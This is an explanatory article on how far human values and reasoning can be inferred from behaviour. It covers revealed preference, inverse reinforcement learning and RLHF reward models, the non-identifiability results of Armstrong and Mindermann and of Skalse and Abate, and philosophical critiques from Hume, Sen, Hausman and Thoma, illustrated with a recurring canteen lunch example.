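# Limits of inferring human values and reasoning from behavioural data

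## What does it mean to infer values or reasoning from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what people do to what they care about. Economists do it when they estimate tastes from purchases, and designers of recommender systems do it when they rank videos by clicks. AI developers do it too, because they train models on records of what people choose, rate and write, and often take those records to show what people value and how they reason. Some of these records are behavioural data, which capture what people do, such as choosing, clicking or rating, without their own account of why. Others are text data, which capture what people have written or said, including explanations, arguments and ordinary conversation.

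If an office worker orders lentil soup from the same canteen every weekday, the till records each order and nothing else. Learning about the worker from that record requires four inferences, each of which can go wrong independently.

The first step is from act to choice. An order counts as a choice only if the worker had alternatives and knew about them, and the till does not record what had sold out by two o'clock. The second step is from choice to preference, which is a ranking of one option above another. The worker may well rank soup above curry, but may also order soup out of habit or because the curry queue is long. The third step is from preference to value, meaning something a person treats as worth caring about and can cite as a reason for preferring one thing to another. Thrift would explain the soup, and so would a conviction about eating animals. Both explanations fit every order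 so far, and they predict different orders only when the canteen doubles the price of soup.

The remaining inference is from an output to the reasoning behind it. The worker's order looks the same whether they weigh up the whole menu each morning or did so only once, two years ago. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on people's finished answers to a mathematics problem, a correct answer could have come from a proof, a lucky guess or a copied solution.

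### Revealed preference

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference that an observer attributes to a person based on what that person chose. According to *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018), a rational consumer must value the chosen bundle of goods above any cheaper bundle, because the consumer could have afforded the cheaper one but did not choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a more general rule, that X is at least as good as Y for a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y.

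The rule comes with a consistency test, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Someone who chooses soup when curry is available should not choose curry from a longer menu that still includes soup. Observers can therefore check whether a person's choices fit a stable ranking before they attribute one. If the ranking also meets certain further conditions, such as covering every pair of options and never running in a circle, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem shows that a utility function can represent it. The function gives each outcome a number, and the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of that number.

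### From demonstrations and comparisons to a reward function

Machine learning has a version of the same idea. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, defines success. The rule is easy to write for a board game, since winning scores one and losing scores zero. It is harder to write for driving, because a good driver trades speed against safety and comfort in ways that few drivers could express in numbers.

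Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting the reward function from optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to cases like driving. They treated the expert demonstrator as maximising a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights were unknown.

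Inferring a driver's reward function can be more useful than copying the driver, because a copied habit may fail in situations outside the recordings, whereas a reward function still specifies the goal when the road changes. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also identified the main difficulty, which they named degeneracy, in which many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Later work has stated this problem more precisely in theorems.

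Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons or ratings where IRL typically starts from demonstrations. It trains a model against a reward score fitted to people's judgements of its outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, as three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers.
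2. Annotators, the people whom developers pay or ask to judge outputs, compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model that produces a single number for each answer.
3. The language model generates many answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

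RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning (the first stage above) and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human comparisons are used mainly for tone, helpfulness and style, where no such check exists.

IRL and RLHF developed as largely separate literatures but address much the same problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) make the connection explicit in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. When a language model writes, the situation is the text so far, the available actions are the possible next words or word fragments, and the effect of each action is known exactly because it only lengthens the text. Only the reward is missing, so developers have to build it from human data, which is the task IRL was designed for.

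### Allowing for mistakes

People are not perfectly consistent, and a method that took every choice literally would collapse the first time the office worker ordered curry. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The standard form of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its utility (strictly, its expected utility where the outcome is uncertain), and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. P(c) equals exp(βU(c)) divided by the sum of exp(βU) over all the options. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that a demonstration, a comparison, a physical correction and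 even a decision to switch a robot off can all be treated as Boltzmann choices, provided one specifies what the person was choosing among.

With only two options, and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. It predicts an even split if the scores are equal, about 88% for A if A leads by two points, and about 95% if A leads by three.

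Training runs this calculation in reverse, because the developers know the choices and want the scores. For each comparison, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scored one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31; if it scored one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31. The developers then adjust the reward model to reduce the total penalty over the dataset, which makes the scores fit the choices more closely.

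Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, as Lambert points out, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A larger β can also offset a smaller gap between scores, so we can't tell how strong a preference is from the comparison rate alone. An annotator who picks A 88% of the time might have a mild preference and choose consistently (a gap of one with β at 2), or have a stronger preference and choose less consistently (a gap of two with β at 1).

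*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it matters if researchers choose the wrong value for the rationality parameter β. The tests used simulated people in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares, and then real participants. The researchers first estimated β from feedback on known goals, then used the estimate to infer unknown ones. When the feedback was noisy, the fitted value gave much better results than the customary default of 1. It also helped when people made systematic errors that the Boltzmann formula does not describe. Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it, because a method that assumes few mistakes treats each mistake as evidence of what the person wants. However, estimating β this way requires people to pursue a goal that the researcher has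 set, and the researchers put simplicity ahead of practicality when they designed this step.

### How the fields came to share their words

The terms "utility", "preference" and "reward" came to AI from different places, and mixing them causes some of the confusion about what behavioural data show. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ideas behind them back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a French textbook that taught readers to consider how likely a good or evil is as well as how large. Jeremy Bentham later proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains, and Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, was the first quantitative application of such ideas.

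Most nineteenth-century economists took utility to mean pleasure and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should restrict themselves to rankings. This made preference the basic notion. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Utility, which had once explained preferences, became a number that summarises a ranking. But Samuelson's definition did not prevail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists and psychologists now seem to treat preferences as mental rankings and choices as evidence of them.

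Methods for inferring values from behaviour also draw on psychology and control engineering. The term "reward" comes from experiments on animal learning and from Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, the principle that animals repeat actions with satisfying results. The mathematics of noisy choice also has roots in psychology, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Louis Thurstone from 1927. Control engineering contributed the equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957, which finds the best course of action by calculating the reward still to come at each step. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the reverse problem of finding which objective a given controller was optimising, a direct ancestor of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Engineers borrowed the word "reinforcement" from psychology in the 1960s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive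 Science, the two fields had converged by the end of the century, with algorithms and models of animal learning both correcting their estimates by the difference between expected and actual outcomes.

The merger brought over assumptions as well as terms. An engineer who designs a thermostat decides what counts as success, so the reward is correct by definition, but nobody gets to define what an annotator wants. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF still inherits the premises that all preferences can be expressed as numbers and that a higher score means better behaviour. They argue that it also adds a working assumption of its own, that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for human values. The word "value" changed meaning too. In reinforcement learning it is an estimate of future reward, while in ethics it is closer to what the office worker might cite to explain choosing the soup.

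### The case for reading aims from conduct

Behaviour is useful evidence of what people value because acting means giving something up. The worker who buys soup gives up money and the chance of a curry, whereas someone who tells a survey that they eat healthily gives up nothing and may look better for saying so. People also routinely infer each other's aims from conduct, mostly with success. For example, a bus driver who sees someone sprinting towards the stop with an arm in the air infers that they want to catch the bus, and waits.

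Inferring preferences from choices also has a good scientific record. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but they call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" and credit it as the foundation of modern economics. The philosopher Don Ross defends revealed preference on similar grounds. He holds that preferences are real if attributing them helps to explain and predict behaviour in ways that nothing else does, regardless of what is happening in the person's head. This is a strong defence of inferring preferences from choices, but it gives less support to inferring values from preferences, because a ranking can predict a person's choices well without including the reasons for them.

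In AI training, a further argument for relying on choices, which Lambert treats as central, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer, let alone a formula for goodness. Comparisons draw on judgement that nobody knows how to write down. The argument that choices are informative because people give something up to make them is weaker here. An annotator who clicks on the left-hand answer gives up almost nothing and will not have to live with the result, so in that respect the click is closer to a survey reply than to a purchase.

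### Three kinds of limit

When an inference from behaviour fails, the remedy depends on the reason. Some failures are limits of principle, which more data of the same kind would not remove, however well analysed. For example, a reward model fits comparisons between answers equally well if ten is added to every score, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Degeneracy in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can be serious, because two reward functions that fit the same driving equally well may imply different actions on a new road.

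Other failures occur because nobody has collected or released records that could exist. A till that logged what had sold out would show whether the worker had a choice. In AI, Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers gathered them, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the annotators' answers.

Limits of current method arise when the analysis discards information that the records contain. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they favoured one answer over another. The developers then kept only which answer each annotator preferred before training the reward model.

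A limit on inference may come only from the data collected so far, or it may be a limit of principle, which always applies to a particular kind of data. If thrift and conviction predict different orders once soup costs twice as much, the canteen can double the price and see what the worker orders, so the limit was only one of current data. If two accounts of the worker's motives predict the same order from every possible menu at every price, no till record can distinguish them, though a conversation might.

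## Can a person's goals be recovered from everything they do?

A real till record is short and patchy, but even a complete record of the office worker's choices would not be enough to identify their goals. Suppose an observer knows what the worker would order from every possible menu, at every price and in every kind of weather. Researchers call a rule that gives an action for every situation a policy. An observer who knows the policy can already predict everything the worker will do, so further watching would teach them nothing. To work out the worker's goals, the observer would also need to know, or assume, how the worker gets from goals to actions.

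### If the observer knows how the person plans

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describes a person's surroundings as a set of states. In each state the person picks an action, and the dynamics give the probability of moving to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, usually just below one, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of the same reward now.

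Even if the person chooses perfectly, more than one reward function will fit their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) begins with two ambiguities that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had already distinguished. One is scale, which is as harmless here as it is for reward scores. The other comes from observing the person in too few environments. If the canteen gives a stamp with every soup and a free lunch for ten stamps, the worker may be buying soup for its own sake or for the stamps. The canteen can find out by scrapping the loyalty card and seeing whether the worker still buys soup.

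A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under R′, the person gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The loss is discounted by γ because it comes a step later, so the two cancel. Over a whole sequence of choices, only the loss on leaving the starting state remains, and no choice can change it. R and R′ therefore lead to the same behaviour, though they may look very different.

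Recent work confirms that this ambiguity is general. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem for people who choose noisily in the standard way. Their behaviour fixes the reward for each state and action only up to potential shaping, however rich the data and even if the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from small, finite problems to much more general sets of states and actions.

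Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shortfall by counting unknowns. With ten states and three actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find, but the policy gives only twenty independent probabilities because the three in each state must add up to one. An observer can fit the behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, but this assumes that the worker likes doing whatever they tend to do.

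Researchers get round the problem by adding either an assumption or extra data. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the usual assumption fixes the reward of one reference action in every state. One study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If quitting brings relief, the estimated rewards will still fit the data perfectly but may mispredict what readers would do under new conditions.

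Extra data can also reduce the ambiguity about a person's goals. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant, and another that observing experts with different planning horizons determines the discount factor as well. So if an observer knows how the person plans, much of the ambiguity comes from the limits of current data.

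This ambiguity is also often harmless, because some predictions about new conditions are the same whichever of the fitting rewards one uses. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google used 110 million trips to learn travellers' route preferences and improved the quality of Google Maps' suggested routes by 16–24%. Google did not need to find the one true reward function to suggest better routes.

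*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player responding to an opponent. One fixed pair of strategies may not determine that player's reward, so the paper aims only for a reward that would produce roughly the same responses. A review of travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), adds that the inferred reward can reflect factors missing from the model's description of the situation. For example, a commuter who avoids a bridge because they believe it is closed will appear to dislike bridges if the model omits that belief.

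### If the observer does not know how the person plans

These results all take for granted some rule by which the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They call the rule a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If the observed policy is π, then the observer knows that

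p(R) = π

and has to work out both p and R. The observer gets every advantage in this set-up, including perfect knowledge of the policy and of the environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because a planner can return π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. For example, a worker who orders soup every day might dislike soup but consistently choose badly.

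They then consider how badly an assistant acting on the worker's behalf could do because of this ignorance. They measure this by regret, the gap between the best result the worker could have had and the result the worker got. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant always orders soup. If the worker's reward is −1 for soup and 1 for curry, the regret is 2, which is the maximum. Tossing a coin between the two dishes reduces the worst case to 1, and no strategy does better. Without an assumption about the planner, even a record of every lunch the worker ever ordered would give the assistant no reason to prefer either dish.

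### Three accounts of the same lunches

A tiny example shows how different the fitting accounts can be. Let there be two states, cold days and warm days, and two actions, ordering soup and ordering curry. The worker orders soup on cold days and curry on warm ones. Armstrong and Mindermann define three planner–reward pairs that fit any policy, and they call them degenerate:

- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function R gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
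- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is −R.
- The indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Its reward function is zero everywhere.

| Planner | Rewards on a cold day | Rewards on a warm day | Resulting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | soup 1, curry 0 | soup 0, curry 1 | soup when cold, curry when warm |
| Anti-greedy | soup −1, curry 0 | soup 0, curry −1 | soup when cold, curry when warm |
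| Indifferent | soup 0, curry 0 | soup 0, curry 0 | soup when cold, curry when warm |

Suppose the observer also sees the worker order soup on a mild day. The greedy account gives soup on mild days a reward of 1 and curry 0. The anti-greedy account gives soup −1 and curry 0. The indifferent account adds one more order to the planner's fixed list. Observing more states would never separate the greedy and anti-greedy accounts, because the option with the highest reward under R always has the lowest reward under −R. The indifferent account also fits any behaviour, since its planner is just the policy itself. Extra environments therefore do not help here, although they help a great deal when the observer knows the planner.

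Each account implies a different way to help the worker. If the greedy account is right, an assistant should order soup on cold days. If the anti-greedy account is right, the worker has been getting the wrong lunch all along, and the assistant should order curry. If the indifferent account is right, it does not matter what the assistant orders.

The same reversal works for more realistic accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If p and R together produce the observed policy, then so do −p and −R. Any sensible description of the worker can therefore be reversed. If the lunches fit someone who likes hot food, watches their spending and sometimes forgets the specials, they fit equally well someone who hates hot food, wants to waste money and plans against their own goals.

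### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits, does not help rule out the twin, though most people would dismiss it as contrived. They measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

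Their argument starts from the fact that applying a planner to a reward that fits with it produces the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The indifferent pair consists of a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy, plus a reward of zero. The greedy pair consists of a reward of 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, plus a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs a couple more minus signs. The complexity of all three is therefore within a small constant, c, of that of the simplest fitting pair. The sign-flipped twin adds only two minus signs to the sensible account, so its complexity is within c of that account's.

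Armstrong and Mindermann prove these bounds assuming that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. The assumption matters because complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of the worker is the single symbol 0 and every rival takes millions of symbols. Such a language would clearly be unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable one is a long-standing open problem.

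The size of c also matters because simplicity priors typically halve the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program. A difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one, so two accounts can be "of comparable complexity" in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense while a simplicity prior still clearly favours one of them. The theorem does not determine which one, so a preference for the sensible account over its twin could result merely from the choice of programming language.

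Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because it has to include so much detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. The greedy account needs none of this, because it treats everything the person does as exactly what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one, though they accept that this is only indicative.

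The central result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable account turned out to be simple, it would be only roughly as simple as the degenerate accounts, so Occam's razor would still not pick it out. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the degenerate accounts over the reasonable one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair. If the planner and reward had to be about equally complex, a programmer could balance them by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch these arguments, so a better measure might exist, but an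 easy fix is unlikely.

### People manage it all the time

The obvious objection is that people do infer goals from behaviour. A bus driver who sees someone sprinting for the stop correctly works out that they want to catch the bus. People also start doing this early. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 18 months watched an adult writing with a marker, which then rolled off the table unseen. When the adult began to search, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects. They had apparently inferred a goal from a few seconds of behaviour, and are very unlikely to have considered whether the adult was an anti-greedy planner who wanted to avoid the marker.

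Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer each other's goals from behaviour. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so they conclude that people must rely on more than a preference for simple explanations. They call the extra beliefs normative assumptions. These beliefs concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and the observer does not learn them from the behaviour. Because people make similar assumptions, they mostly agree in how they interpret each other. Philosophers of interpretation have a similar idea, the principle of charity.

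Some of the assumptions can be quite weak. If we assume only that what a person does usually serves their goals better than most of the alternatives would, we can exclude the anti-greedy account, on which the worker always picks the worst option, and the indifferent account, on which no option is better than any other. We can't yet exclude the greedy account, on which the worker never makes a mistake. To do that, we also have to assume that people sometimes fail to get what they want, and we need some idea of when, which is much harder to write down.

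People also differ in how they explain behaviour and in what they count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of rational choice. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who builds in one view of what counts as a mistake is therefore taking a side, at least in the harder cases.

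Evidence from child development complicates the claim that nobody learns these assumptions from observation. Langley and colleagues report that, in a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins, environment explained more than genes did of the differences in how well children understood other minds. Children also did better if their parents often talked to them about thoughts and feelings. But such talk is text data rather than behavioural data, so children may acquire their assumptions from other people without deriving them from conduct alone.

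Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to test whether an observer could avoid the assumptions by looking inside the person's head. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens, but if she wants to flatter him by losing, she has read his confidence as a sign that he does. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her decision used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we could trust that a variable labelled "card estimate" really was one. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what patterns in her brain stood for. In practice, we would watch her play when she knew Bob's hand. That would settle the matter for most of us because we already assume that people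 with full information tend to get what they want.

### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

Any IRL method has to include a model of how people plan, and that model will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three standard models can tolerate. The three are Boltzmann rationality; the optimality model, in which people always choose the best action; and the maximum causal entropy model, in which people trade reward against keeping their choices random.

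Skalse and Abate use two standards for judging an inferred reward. The looser standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Model | Errors it tolerates under the looser standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided that people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong value for how reliably people choose |
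| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann result means that a developer inferring goals from behaviour does not need to know exactly how people's mistakes are distributed, as long as the best action is still the most common one. This condition does not always hold, because some human errors are systematic. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may light up more often than not.

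Because of potential shaping, inference under any of the three models can go badly wrong if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Suppose the worker's discount factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. Shaping a reward function with γ = 0.99 leaves the worker's behaviour unchanged. But under the observer's 0.98, the shaping payments don't fully cancel, which leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) for reaching each state s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large. If it is 1,000 in one state, the extra reward there is 10, which is much larger than any reward in a true reward function that runs from −1 to 1. The worker chooses the same lunches under the original and shaped rewards, so the observer must draw the same conclusion in both cases, and that conclusion must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

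Errors about the dynamics cause similar problems. Suppose the dish of the day is fish or lamb with equal probability, and the worker never chooses between them directly. A worker who values each at 1 behaves just like one who values fish at 101 and lamb at −99, because both expect 1 on average. If the observer puts the chance of fish at 49% instead of 50%, they still calculate an expected reward of 1 for the first worker, but they get −1 for the second and wrongly conclude that this worker should avoid the dish.

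In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result, as they had supposed in 2023 that it would. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. They also showed that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics may fail under another that differs only slightly. This matters because a reward function is supposed to be the part that transfers to new situations.

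These results describe worst cases, which can be unrealistic. Few people value fish at 101 and lamb at −99, and a modest limit on the size of rewards would exclude that example. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out some reward functions in advance. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Better psychological models should therefore help in practice, though they will not guarantee correct inferences.

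Standard models assume that people discount future rewards by the same factor at every step, but behavioural scientists find that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. A hyperbolic discounter is most impatient about short delays, and may plan to eat salad tomorrow and then order chips when tomorrow comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of how far behaviour determines goals to include such people. It has to distinguish several types of planner, including "naïve" and "sophisticated" ones, so a more realistic model of discounting requires further assumptions about how people plan.

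### What she wants and what ought to be done

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of a much older problem. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be the case. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". The comparison is useful because both conclusions need a premise that the data do not supply. But it can also mislead, because what a person wants is itself a matter of fact. A detective can conclude that a burglar was after the silver without concluding that anyone should help the burglar get it.

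In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be to argue that no method that learns from records of human choices can supply an AI system with the right values. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding of the options, and the record looks the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that more behavioural data cannot resolve the ambiguity, because it records what people chose and not what they ought to have chosen.

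Whether a person made a choice out of commitment or misunderstanding is a factual question, separate from Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The factual question may be hard to answer from the choice alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give, but an interviewer could ask the person, or explain the options again and see whether the answer changes. Hume's problem would remain even if we knew exactly what every annotator wanted and why, because we would still need a further premise to conclude that a model ought to act accordingly.

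Spizzirri considers whether developers can simply assume such a premise and use data to fill in the details. He objects that this moves the gap between facts and values without closing it. He is right, but Hume's argument shows only that we cannot derive the premise from facts, not that we cannot have one or that all premises are equally arbitrary. People can state, criticise and revise a premise such as "Give people what they would want if they understood the options, unless it harms others", even though they could not have derived it from sales records.

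## Does a choice show a preference, and a preference a value?

Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, hoping to rid economics of utility. Beck (2024) writes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson tried to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on choices alone, such as the Weak Axiom.

Paul Samuelson set out to eliminate utility from the theory of consumer choice, and he got part of the way. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added the restrictions that were still missing, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The programme therefore gave economists the tools to calculate utility instead of eliminating it. They now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from menus that nobody has offered yet.

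Beck distinguishes this research programme from two philosophical claims often made alongside it. One is that economists should accept only choices as evidence. The other, which philosophers dispute most, is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. If this second claim were true, a careful record of someone's choices would be enough to identify their preferences, without any inference.

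### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent from the choices alone. A dinner guest might take nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but take an apple if there were two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking a particular apple and z is taking the other one, the guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This breaks the Weak Axiom, because adding an option should not reverse the order of the first two.

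The guest is only being polite, since taking the last apple would leave none for anyone else, while taking one of two would not. The menu changes what the act means, so an observer who knows nothing about table manners will see a contradiction where there is none. Sen concludes that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

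The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, the guest never reverses a preference. This is a good reply, because anyone can see whether an apple is the last one. However, somebody still has to decide that being the last apple matters and being on the left of the basket does not, and that requires knowing about manners. An observer who could relabel options freely would never find anyone inconsistent, since no two occasions are exactly alike. The reward models used in RLHF have the opposite problem. They normally score each answer independently of the alternatives, so they cannot represent an answer that is acceptable beside one alternative and rude beside another.

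People also care about how a choice comes about. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences may depend on who makes the choice. An office worker may be delighted when a colleague hands them the last bread roll, but never take it themselves.

Sen's best-known objection concerns commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Someone acts from sympathy if another person's suffering upsets them, so that helping makes them feel better too. Someone acts from commitment if they help because they think it right, even though they expect to be worse off. Suppose the canteen cooks go on strike and the worker supports them by eating a dry sandwich at their desk. An observer who assumes that people choose whatever is best for themselves will wrongly conclude that the worker no longer likes soup.

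The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking that already includes everything the person considers relevant. On this definition, the worker does prefer the sandwich, given the strike. This ties choice more closely to preference, but it makes values harder to infer from preferences, because a preference now combines taste, manners and moral commitment, and the ranking alone does not show which of them produced it.

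### What the chooser believed

Hausman also argues that choices show preferences only in combination with beliefs. Beck illustrates this with the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Games raise a related problem, because a player has preferences among the outcomes that the opponent's move will decide but never gets to choose among them, so no choice could reveal those preferences.

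Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the critics' point about beliefs but argues that it commits economists only to "a limited mentalism" about the options. They must describe the options as the chooser sees them, but can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. Sam chose a spoonful of what looked like avocado cream, and Sam's choices among options described in that way may be perfectly regular.

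Beck reports that Thoma wants to keep the rest of the mind out of it partly so that economists can avoid taking sides in disputes about psychology and can apply their theory to choosers who reach decisions in very different ways. She also doubts that the preferences in economic models match anything in people's heads. Someone might drink coffee on most days for the taste, but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist needs options as specific as "coffee on a day with no important meeting", and few people consciously rank those.

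Beck replies that economists can have the same advantages without reducing preferences to behaviour. They could identify a preference by its causes and effects and leave open how the brain produces it. Beck also defends the older objection that a mere pattern of behaviour explains nothing. If preferring the vegetarian option just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means only that she chose it because she chose it.

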